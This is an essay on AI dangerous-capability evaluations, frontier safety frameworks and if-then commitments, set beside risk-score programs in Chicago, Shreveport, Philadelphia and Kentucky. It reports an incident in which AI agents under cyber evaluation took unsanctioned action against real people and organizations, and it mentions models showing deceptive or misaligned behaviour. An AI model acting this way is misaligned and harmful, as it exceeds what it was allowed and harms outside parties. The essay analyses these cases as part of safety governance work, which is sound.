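# Risk Scores Without Committed Responses in Dangerous Capability Evaluation

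## What a risk score is and what a committed response adds

A risk score is a number or grade for how likely or severe a harm is. Police forces score people and places, courts score defendants and hospitals score patients. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also graded their own models by the harm they could help someone do. A score can exist without any agreement about what should follow from it. A committed response is an action, with an owner and a deadline, that an organization agrees to before it knows the score.

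Two hypothetical companies each give a new AI model the same 100-question biology test, having set a threshold of 60 beforehand. Both models score 71. At the first company, a rule adopted in January requires the head of security to restrict the model to a short list of vetted users within five working days of any score above the threshold, and to keep the restriction in place until new misuse filters work. She restricts access within the deadline. At the second company, the score goes into a report for a meeting, where attendees find it concerning, ask for more analysis and move on to the launch schedule.

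The second company may still do everything the first one did, perhaps sooner, but it doesn't have to. If it launches without new filters, it breaks no promise, and an outsider reviewing its conduct a year later would have no commitment to check it against.

### Thresholds, triggers and what follows them

The line at 60 is a threshold, the level of a score or capability at which a stated consequence should follow. The second company stated no consequence, so its line barely fits this definition. The 71 is a trigger, an event in which a model reaches a threshold or testers can no longer rule out that it has. If both companies believe that real danger starts at around 80, 60 is an alert threshold, which is below the dangerous level and leaves time to prepare the response.

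An override is a decision not to take the action the company committed to for a given score. The head of security might learn that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, conclude that the 71 means little, and leave access as it was, and she could be right. In a lapse, the five days run out without anyone making a decision. The two look the same to outsiders unless the company records its overrides.

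The follow-through rate is the share of triggers after which the organization carried out the committed response in time. Suppose a company has had 20 triggers. It acted on time after 14, acted late after two, overrode three and forgot one, so its rate is 70 percent. That figure alone doesn't show negligence, since some of the overrides may have been sound. Nobody could calculate a rate for the second invented company, because it has no committed response and no deadline.

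A result above a threshold can lead to an action, a review, a disclosure or nothing. An action changes the model or access to it. A review informs the organization, and a disclosure informs a board, a regulator or the public. Developers often leave unclear which of these a threshold calls for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds mark the point where risks warrant deeper inspection and, "in some cases", heightened safeguards. A company could satisfy a threshold of that kind with a review alone.

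A review's value depends on whether the model is withheld until the reviewers finish. If it is, delay costs the company money, so somebody will want an answer. A slow review has the same effect as no review if the launch continues in the meantime.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

For AI developers, the score usually comes from a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Testers can't responsibly have an amateur try to build a weapon with a model's help, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such evaluations as proxies. Testers can, for example, check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on the relevant biology.

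Proxies differ in how closely they resemble the real task. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, starts from an ideal experiment in which determined novices get a model, basic equipment and some money, and testers compare their success with that of a group without the model. Laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless stand-in are a step below this. Question-and-answer tests are further down, and were the most common kind when the primer appeared because they are quick and cheap. They are designed to be easier than the real task, so a model that fails one probably can't do the real task either, provided the testers got its best work out of it, but a model that passes may still be of little use to a would-be attacker.

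Two studies of novices from early 2026 show how much the choice of proxy can matter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without instructors, and half were given the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

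The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Only nine people across both groups finished the core sequence, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. Still, the tested models could have crossed a developer's threshold set on the computer-based problems, but would not have crossed one set on completed laboratory work.

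The cyber tests raise a similar problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

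In both fields the test measures an ability. Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it, safeguards that fail to stop them, and a target that can't protect itself. If the concern is that the model itself might act badly, its tendency to do so matters as well as its ability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the two as separate things to assess.

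Even as a measure of ability, the score is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study, models testing as a source of lower bounds on what AI systems can do. Better prompting, more computing time or a slightly later version of the model can all raise the result. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on the same network. A trigger therefore has to include cases where testers can't rule a capability out. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

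The tests themselves can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation in which the models had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

### How developers came to publish frameworks

A frontier safety framework is the document in which an AI developer sets out its thresholds, evaluations and responses. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, which was advising several companies in 2023 and described the approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy on September 19 of that year. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety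 Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text reproduced in the document archive AGORA, commits signatories to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to state what they will do if a model reaches them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments are voluntary, but lawmakers and regulators have since picked up the idea of such thresholds in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

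One of the Seoul promises is easy to check because it specified who had to act and by when. Each company was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including two, Magic and NVIDIA, that were not original signatories. By that count, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework by about ten months after the deadline.

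The most definite statements in the frameworks are if-then commitments, which say publicly that if a model has a given capability, then given safeguards or a halt will follow. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) shows how much of the response a company can settle in advance. If a model crossed an evaluation threshold and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on before training any further. If they were not ready, training would stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, they would write new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming. If the model was in fact near the dangerous level, training would wait for the safeguards. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to the model's weights (the files needed to run it) and senior executives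 would consider deleting them. A designated officer had to ensure that the company followed these steps and report to the board every quarter.

So under the policy, the review took place during a pause that lasted until the review ended. The policy set few calendar deadlines for these steps, though a pause partly serves the same purpose. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, left more undecided. As the Carnegie Endowment primer observes, it listed capability levels and possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

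Anthropic also put a number on its alert threshold. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the alert at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model just under the alert at one test would be at no more than four-sixths of the dangerous level at the next, which left room for another 1.5-fold increase while staff ran the tests. The arithmetic is correct, but the margin depends on the company knowing roughly where the danger begins.

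### Policing and medicine as comparisons

The record of what AI developers have done at their thresholds is short. Police forces, courts and hospitals have used risk scores for longer and on far more cases, and researchers have counted how often staff acted on a score and studied what happened to the people concerned. This research is the best available evidence on what people in an organization do with a warning when nobody has settled who must respond. There is no obvious reason why engineers should be better than nurses or police officers at acting on a score in that situation. However, the percentages from those fields should not be applied to AI.

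One reason is that a developer releases only a handful of major models a year, and only some of them reach a threshold. If it follows through on three of four triggers, its rate is 75 percent, but one different decision would have made it 50 or 100 percent. Outcomes are even scarcer. A hospital can compare deaths before and after it introduces a warning score, but the disasters that AI thresholds are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice.

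AI developers also evaluate models they built themselves, unlike a hospital assessing a patient. The same company chooses the test, sets the threshold, interprets the result, and loses sales or time when it responds. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem to VentureBeat in 2023, speaking of "a temptation to make the tests too easy".

A developer that pauses may lose customers and staff to a competitor that carries on, and if the competitor is reckless, the pause may not even reduce the danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* lists competition between laboratories among the things that can stop people from acting on test results, however good the results are. Anticipating this problem in 2023, METR suggested that a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing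 hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe.

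## Whether to settle the response before the test

A test for dangerous capabilities prevents harm only if somebody acts differently because of the result. Doctors judge diagnostic tests the same way. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* calls a test useful only if the result is likely to influence the patient's care. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the practical value of dangerous capability evaluations depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions. With a few invented figures, we can work out what a test is worth and how reliably a company has to act on its result.

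### What a test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model unprotected would do 100 units of harm. Holding a model until protections are ready prevents that harm but causes a loss of 10 units, whether or not the model is dangerous. A test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones.

If the company ignores the test and releases everything, its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If it holds everything, its loss is 10. Holding is better whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent, because at 10 percent the expected loss from releasing equals the loss from holding.

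Now suppose the company uses the test on 100 such models, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. The test flags 18 of the dangerous ones and 8 of the safe ones. Holding those 26 costs 260, and the two dangerous models that the test missed cause 200 in harm. The total is 460, or 4.6 per model. That is 5.4 less per model than holding everything, so the company should pay at most 5.4 per model for the test.

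All this assumes that the company holds every flagged model. Suppose instead that it holds a flagged model with probability q. Per model, the holds now cost 2.6q, the flagged dangerous models that it releases anyway do harm of 18(1 − q), and the missed ones still do harm of 2:

2 + 2.6q + 18(1 − q) = 20 − 15.4q

When q is zero, the cost is 20, the same as without a test. When q is one half, the cost is 12.3, which is still worse than holding everything without testing. The test beats holding everything only when 15.4q is more than 10, so q has to exceed about 65 percent.

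That break-even is demanding because it compares the test with the best the company could do without it. A company that ignores two flags in five would probably not hold every model without the test. If it would release every model instead, the test is an improvement at any q above zero.

The 20 percent was a guess, so other values are worth trying. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Pauker and Kassirer developed for doctors deciding whether to treat, test or do neither. A test is worth running only when the prior chance of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, the disease is too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above the upper limit, it is too likely to leave untreated even after a negative one.

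The same limits exist for the invented company. If the chance of danger is p, holding flagged models prevents an expected 90p of harm. The holds cost 10 × [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)], or 8p + 1. The net saving is 82p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/82, or about 1.2 percent. The upper limit is 50 percent, where holding flagged models costs as much as holding every model, counting the harm from dangerous models the test misses.

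| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release all | Hold all | Hold all flagged | q needed to beat the best policy without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1.18 | None is enough |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 1.9 | Any above 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 2.8 | Any above 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 4.6 | 65% |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 6.4 | 85% |
| 40% | 40 | 10 | 8.2 | 94% |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100%, and then only a tie |

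The response has to be more reliable when danger is more likely. If the chance of danger is 5 percent, the company's alternative to testing is to release everything, and acting on flags even occasionally is better than that. If the chance is 40 percent, the company could hold everything instead, and it would do worse by testing and acting on nine out of ten flags.

### The case for deciding early

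One objection to settling the response before the test is that the company seems to lose nothing by waiting. If holding flagged models is the best policy, it can read the result and then hold the model. According to Stanley Fischer's 1988 paper *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, economists long had the same doubt about fixed rules for central banks, because a central bank with discretion could do whatever a good rule prescribed.

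Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed what was wrong with this argument. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built. Once people have built there, though, the government's best option is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays. If everyone had believed from the start that there would be no levees, nobody would have built houses there.

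Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In the simplest case, people make a choice in one period, partly based on the policy they expect in the next. By the second period that choice has been made, so a government that picks the best policy for the situation ignores how expecting that policy affected the choice. Picking the best policy at each moment gives the best overall result only if expectations don't affect the earlier choice, or if that choice doesn't affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem can arise even when officials are intelligent, well-intentioned and far-sighted.

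A product team that expects management to release a flagged model anyway has little reason to prepare misuse filters, which makes a hold more costly. By launch day, customers are waiting and the filters are still months away. In the example, a flagged model has an 18 in 26, or 69 percent, chance of being dangerous, so holding it is worth any cost up to 69. If poor preparation has raised the cost of a hold from 10 to 75, release is the better choice, even for a manager who counts the harm in full. The mistake was letting the cost grow, which a commitment that staff believed in January could have prevented. If staff had prepared well enough to halve the original cost of a hold, the policy of holding flagged models would have cost 3.3 instead of 4.6, not counting the cost of preparation.

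There is some testimony that commitments do work this way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, published a personal account of the company's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in February 2026. He believes the policy got Anthropic to make its models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help, on chemical and biological weapons. He writes that researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because of the policy, and that departments with other priorities had to cooperate. This is one insider's judgment, with no other company for comparison, and he is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it got.

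Sunk costs and deadlines, like poor preparation, push a company toward releasing a flagged model. Money already spent on training is gone whether or not the company releases the model, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but the people who spent it may find that hard to accept. A missed deadline is a real loss, and the company bears it at once, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, and later. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, it loses 6.9 by releasing a flagged model and 10 by holding it, so it will release the model even if it calculates its own losses correctly. A commitment changes this only if the company would also lose something by breaking it.

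Even people with no deadline and no product to sell may ask for more certainty than the stakes justify. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, treatment was calculated to be worthwhile once the chance of tuberculosis reached around 2 to 3 percent, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. Perhaps they mind a death from their own treatment more than a death from a disease they left untreated. The calculations may also leave out real constraints, such as an overstretched clinic. But if a manager wanted to be 80 percent sure that a model was dangerous before holding it back, every flagged model in the example would be released.

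Jon Elster, a theorist of self-binding, gives a wider set of reasons in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000). People restrict their own future choices to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it or keep themselves from learning that it exists. A developer could remove an option by giving somebody outside the product team sole power to open access to a model. It could attach a penalty to an option by promising publicly not to take it.

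Elster later doubted that this describes politics well. In the preface to the same book, he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". He finds the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view of constitutions. A company's commitment probably binds the leaders who make it, but also the product team and later leaders, who may never have agreed to it.

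Stokey's *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) argues that the purpose of a rule can be to bind other people. Misguided, greedy or short-sighted people sometimes hold office, and a rule that is hard to change limits the damage they do. The paper also describes a substitute for rules. If the same situation keeps recurring and everyone is patient enough, concern for reputation can lead a policymaker to keep promises. This works best when the public can see a broken promise. AI developers release few major models and run many of their tests in private, so reputation is likely to discipline them less than it does a central bank.

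In the 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky bases his argument for if-then commitments more on disagreement about when dangerous AI will arrive than on temptation. People who expect it soon and people who expect it late or never can accept the same conditional promise. The first group expects the promise to bring safeguards soon, and the others expect it to require little beyond running the tests. Developers don't have to add the safeguards to models without the dangerous capability, so the promise doesn't slow work before the risk is real.

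The table supports his claim, with one qualification. A skeptic who puts the danger at 1 percent would prefer to release everything, for an expected loss of 1. Holding flagged models raises that only slightly, to 1.18, because of false alarms. Someone who puts the danger at 40 percent would otherwise hold everything, for an expected loss of 10, and holding only flagged models lowers that to 8.2. But this person gains from the compromise only if the company does hold flagged models more than 94 percent of the time, so a vague promise that satisfies the skeptic may not benefit them.

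Deciding on the response early also helps the people who write the tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) starts the design of an evaluation from the decision it is meant to inform. If testers know that a result above a threshold will lead to restricted access, they can concentrate on results near that threshold, where an error would change what the company does.

### The case for waiting

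Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore whatever he said later. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. They can trust the earlier one because everyone knows beforehand that the song will ruin his judgment. It is harder to know whether to trust a manager on launch day, who is under more pressure than the people who wrote the rule but has also seen the test results and may know things they couldn't.

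The primer acknowledges that current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived in another year or two, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. It also says that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many minor incidents. By 2026 Karnofsky was more doubtful, writing that binding commitments were "harder to get right than I'd thought". A badly chosen commitment can take safety staff away from more useful work, and people who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

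How much ignorance matters depends on what the people who wrote the rule got wrong. If they overestimated the danger, the damage is small. When the true chance that a model is dangerous is 1 percent, holding flagged models leads to a total loss only 0.18 higher than releasing everything. If they chose a test that measures the wrong thing, the damage is much larger. Suppose the test still flags 26 models in 100, but these are no more likely to be dangerous than the rest. A company that follows the rule perfectly loses 2.6 from holding the flagged models and 14.8 from harm caused by the models it releases. The total of 17.4 is far more than it would lose by holding every model.

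The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior. Models have since shown such behavior, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. A defender of discretion could instead conclude that a threshold set in 2020 would have been in the wrong place. The example can't settle which of them is right, but it does show that the "if" is easier to write than the "then", since by the post's own account nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate.

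*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) responds to the objection that too little is known to set rules in advance by proposing to publish early rules and improve them, as companies do with products. This is sensible when the first mistakes do little harm. But it loses some of the benefit of commitment, because staff have less reason to prepare for a rule if they expect management to revise it before it becomes burdensome.

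Committing to hold flagged models can be worthwhile even with many false alarms, as long as a hold causes little loss. If the test wrongly flagged half of all safe models instead of a tenth, holding every flagged model would give an expected loss of 7.8, still less than holding everything. The test would stop being useful only if the false-alarm rate reached about 78 percent. But suppose that a hold causes a loss of 60, perhaps because it means a long pause in development, and that the test wrongly flags 20 percent of safe models. Following the test then gives an expected loss of 22.4, compared with 20 for releasing everything. A commitment to a severe response therefore needs a more accurate test than a commitment to restrict access for a few weeks.

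The right threshold can also vary widely with circumstances. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors worked through invented cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV. Their choices implied a threshold for treatment of 3.4 percent probability of tuberculosis for unstable hospital patients and about 80 percent for stable ones. A single threshold for both groups would be badly wrong for one of them, but that is more a reason to include the patient's condition in the rule than to have no rule. A developer could similarly set a lower threshold for a model whose weights it plans to publish, since it can't take them back.

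The strongest objection to fixed responses is that they give people a reason to misread the test. Karnofsky writes that declaring certain thresholds crossed would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own, with little visible public benefit, and that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company judged unreasonably. But there was room for interpretation, and Anthropic cited the ambiguity of its preset capability levels as one reason for dropping its pause commitment.

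The same formula can account for this pressure. Suppose that staff declare only a share r of the results that a neutral reader would count as flags, and that the results they explain away are no safer than the others. If the company holds every model with a declared flag, its loss is 20 − 15.4r. With r at 60 percent the loss is 10.8, which is worse than holding everything, although the company's official follow-through rate is 100 percent. If the company holds only a share q of the declared models, r × q has to exceed 65 percent to do better than holding everything. A strict rule raises q but may lower r. With discretion, nothing automatically follows from an alarming score, so staff can report it more freely, but q may be low for the same reason.

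### A default that people can override

A company can compromise between a rigid rule and a free choice by holding every flagged model by default and letting a named person release one for stated reasons. Whether this is an improvement depends on how good the reasons are. The formula with q assumes that the company's releases are unrelated to which flagged models are dangerous. Suppose instead that the named person can tell perfectly which ones are dangerous, and releases only the eight in 26 that are safe. The company then acts on 69 percent of its flags and its cost is 3.8, less than under the rigid rule. If the person released eight of the 26 at random, the company would act on the same share of its flags, but its cost would be 9.3.

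The possible gain from overrides is small next to the possible loss. Perfect overrides lower the loss by 0.8 per model, but releasing one flagged model in 20 at random raises it by 0.77, nearly as much. An override reduces the expected loss only if the chance of danger, given everything the person now knows, is below 10 percent. A flagged model starts with a 69 percent chance of being dangerous, so the new evidence has to be about 20 times as likely to turn up for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

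Some plausible reasons fail this standard. If leaked test questions make the result worthless, the head of security's estimate of the danger returns to 20 percent, and she should still hold the model until she has a clean result. Releasing it would make sense only if her initial estimate had been below 10 percent.

Evidence from hiring suggests that people overrate their reasons for overruling a test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendations, and some might have known things about an applicant that it missed. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. Hiring a call-center worker differs greatly from judging a model's ability to help build a weapon, and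 managers get far more practice at it than evaluators do. But if private knowledge often justified ignoring the score, the managers who overruled it more often should not have ended up with worse hires.

The override needs to be harder to use than the default. Before a release, the company can require written reasons, including an estimate of the remaining danger, and give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. It can also keep the model on hold until that person decides, so that a missed deadline doesn't count as permission. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and suggested that changes to economic rules might take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Two years is several generations of AI models, but a developer could apply the same principle by having any rule change take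 effect with the next model rather than the one it has just tested.

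## Police and courts that received scores without a settled response

On March 26, 2013, the Chicago Police Department used a risk score and a threshold to list the 426 people it thought most likely to be involved in gun violence, but left its district commanders to decide how to respond.

### Chicago's list

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind the list from arrest records. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) says the first version used only two facts about a person: how many times police had arrested them with someone who later became a homicide victim, and how many links they had one step further out, through someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model covered five years and gave recent links more weight. It expressed a person's risk of being killed as a multiple of the general public's. For people with many links,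 the multiple ran into the thousands, probably because of the curve the modelers had fitted, so they capped it at "500+".

Each district was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and of everyone who scored 500 or more. In practice, headquarters staff reviewed the names, added their own intelligence and left some high scorers off the list.

Commanders could largely decide for themselves what to do with the names. Headquarters encouraged them to use its existing programs against gang violence, and said it would hold them to account at COMPSTAT, the regular meetings where commanders report to their superiors. The researchers watched 48 presentations there. In 33, nobody mentioned the list, and in six, someone mentioned it but no discussion followed. In the other nine, senior officers gave some advice, such as letting beat officers make the first contact or finding ways to detain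 people on the list for longer, but the researchers saw no sign that anyone checked whether commanders followed it.

The researchers also interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. Seven districts sent officers to make contact, usually at people's homes. Ten gave officers the names and told them to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list. Five did some of both. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited people with a nonprofit that arranges services for former offenders, and told them or their families about the risk. Saunders and colleagues doubted whether the pilot counted as a prevention strategy.

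To estimate its effect, they started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They weighted this group to closely resemble the people on the list in age, arrest history and other respects, which left a comparison group equivalent to 273 people. Over the next year, people on the list had 0.80 times the comparison group's risk of being shot and 1.04 times its risk of being murdered. The standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 0.37 to 1.75 for being shot and 0.28 to 3.9 for being murdered, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

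After the list came out, homicides across the city fell by about four a month. But the researchers found falls at least as large when they moved the assumed start date to any of the six months before the real one, so the decline had begun before the list.

The list did change what police did. People on it were about 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded police contact, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group, and its interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The model estimated who was likely to be killed, but the department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to solve crimes.

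### Six more years of scores

The police disputed the conclusion that the pilot had not reduced gun violence, according to Upturn (2017), a group that studies predictive systems in criminal justice. They said they were already using the fifth version of the model by the time the evaluation appeared. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that nobody evaluated versions two to five.

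Later versions scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. That could include someone arrested for speeding, but it left out gunshot victims with no arrests. The score now gave a person's chance of becoming a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting, so a commander couldn't tell from it whether to protect someone or investigate them.

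Under written orders, police used the scores to help decide whom to refer to a program that connected people with social services, and could also consider them when selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers included the scores in arrest reports. Police also used them to pick people for targeted busts, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. Yet several senior officers, including a bureau chief, told the inspectors that the models were meant only for the social services program. One commander guessed that 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates, while the department's data listed 16.3 percent as confirmed members.

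The Chicago Office of Inspector General found few controls on the scores. Any sworn officer could look one up. The only training material for commanders described the third version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training. The sheriff's office, prosecutors and the mayor's office all received scores, although senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person who had stayed out of trouble for more than two years kept the same score.

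The department shut the program down on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. It had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models. As late as January 2019 it had no plan for running them without the grant, and by August it still hadn't obtained the algorithm from the university. The timing suggests that the program ended more because of money than because of evidence.

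### A planned response that lapsed in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, did plan a response. They ran a randomized trial in 2012, which RAND, a research organization that also evaluated the Chicago pilot, reported in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Police analysts divided districts into 400-foot squares and estimated each square's chance of at least one property crime in the next month. They based these estimates on recent crimes, vandalism, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole. The map showed squares with a chance of 40 to 60 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red.

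Six districts took part for 29 weeks, four with high crime and two with middling crime. At each crime level, the department randomly assigned half the districts to use the forecasts and half to serve as controls. The control districts also ran overtime patrols against property crime, but sent them to places where crimes had already clustered. Forecast and control districts therefore both had officers to send, and the trial compared forecasts with ordinary crime maps.

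District and department leaders were supposed to meet every month to go over the forecasts and agree on tactics, but they never held the meetings. Two of the three forecast districts shared a command, which assigned two cars with two officers each and exempted them from routine calls. These officers stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local property crime, and a detective was on call to follow up. The third district concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its officers patrolled alone and also answered routine calls.

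The hours officers worked on the program in the three districts also fell, from 1,149 in June and 1,316 in July to 410 in September and 351 in December. Staff in the first two districts blamed illness, injuries and leave. In the third, officers could get more attractive overtime elsewhere, and there weren't enough air-conditioned cars for the summer. Nobody attributed the drop to the program's success.

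Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offenses in each forecast district and 24 in each control district. The difference of 16 has a standard error of about 54, so it is not evidence of an effect in either direction. The trial had a good chance of detecting a drop in crime in the forecast districts only if the drop was about 30 percent or more.

For the first four months, while effort was mostly high, the two districts under one command had 35 percent less property crime than their controls. In the last months, their crime rose relative to the controls. The patrols may not explain this pattern, because the advantage was still there in September, after patrol hours had dropped by nearly two-thirds. RAND also ran many such comparisons, and the two groups of districts had drifted just as far apart at several points in the previous five years.

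### Telling officers or giving them a car

The closest test of whether a settled response matters took place in Philadelphia in 2015. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. For every eight-hour shift, a program called HunchLab predicted crime in three 500-foot squares in each district.

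In the "awareness" group, officers heard at roll call where the squares were and were asked to pay attention to them when their other duties allowed. The second group had the same briefing and a marked police car, whose crew had to patrol the squares and was free of routine calls elsewhere. The third group had an unmarked car instead, often with officers in plain clothes. Officers in the control group couldn't see the predictions. Only the two groups with cars had a named crew assigned to the squares for a shift.

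The experiment targeted property crime during the day for three months. The researchers then reassigned the districts at random and targeted violent crime in the evenings for another three months. The table shows the estimated effects relative to the control group, both in the squares and in the blocks around them, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| What the district received | Number of property crimes | Odds of at least one violent crime in a week |
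|---|---|---|
| Briefing at roll call | +11% (−57% to +175%) | +62% (−48% to +448%) |
| Briefing and a marked car | −31% (−73% to +78%) | +40% (−57% to +352%) |
| Briefing and an unmarked car | +13% (−57% to +184%) | −5% (−72% to +212%) |

The 31 percent drop with marked cars is the best-known result, but its interval runs from a fall of nearly three-quarters to a large rise. There was very little crime to prevent. Over three months, the predicted areas in the five control districts together had 68 property crimes, so a 31 percent drop would be about 21 fewer, and only 24 violent crimes. Ratcliffe and colleagues know of no theory that explains why police attention to a place would increase violence.

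Dividing the estimate for marked cars by the estimate for the briefing alone implies about 38 percent fewer property crimes with a marked car. We would expect this if information without an assigned task does little, but the uncertainty is too great to rule out no difference. Crews also carried out only part of the assigned task. Researchers rode along on 101 shifts and found that coverage of the assigned areas reached 50 percent for only about three and a half hours out of eight. Crews made arrests that took them away for the rest of the shift, and cars broke down.

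Some summaries of the trial are more definite than its data. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a US Justice Department profile, rates the program "Ineffective". It reports that property crime fell 46 percent with marked cars and that violent crime rose under both the briefing and the marked cars, and it describes all three changes as statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues report that none of them was significant, and their 46 percent figure is for the eight hours after the patrols ended.

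### A presumption that judges could set aside

Kentucky's courts came closer to a committed response. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and created a presumption that defendants with low or moderate scores would be released without having to put up money. Judges could still override that presumption.

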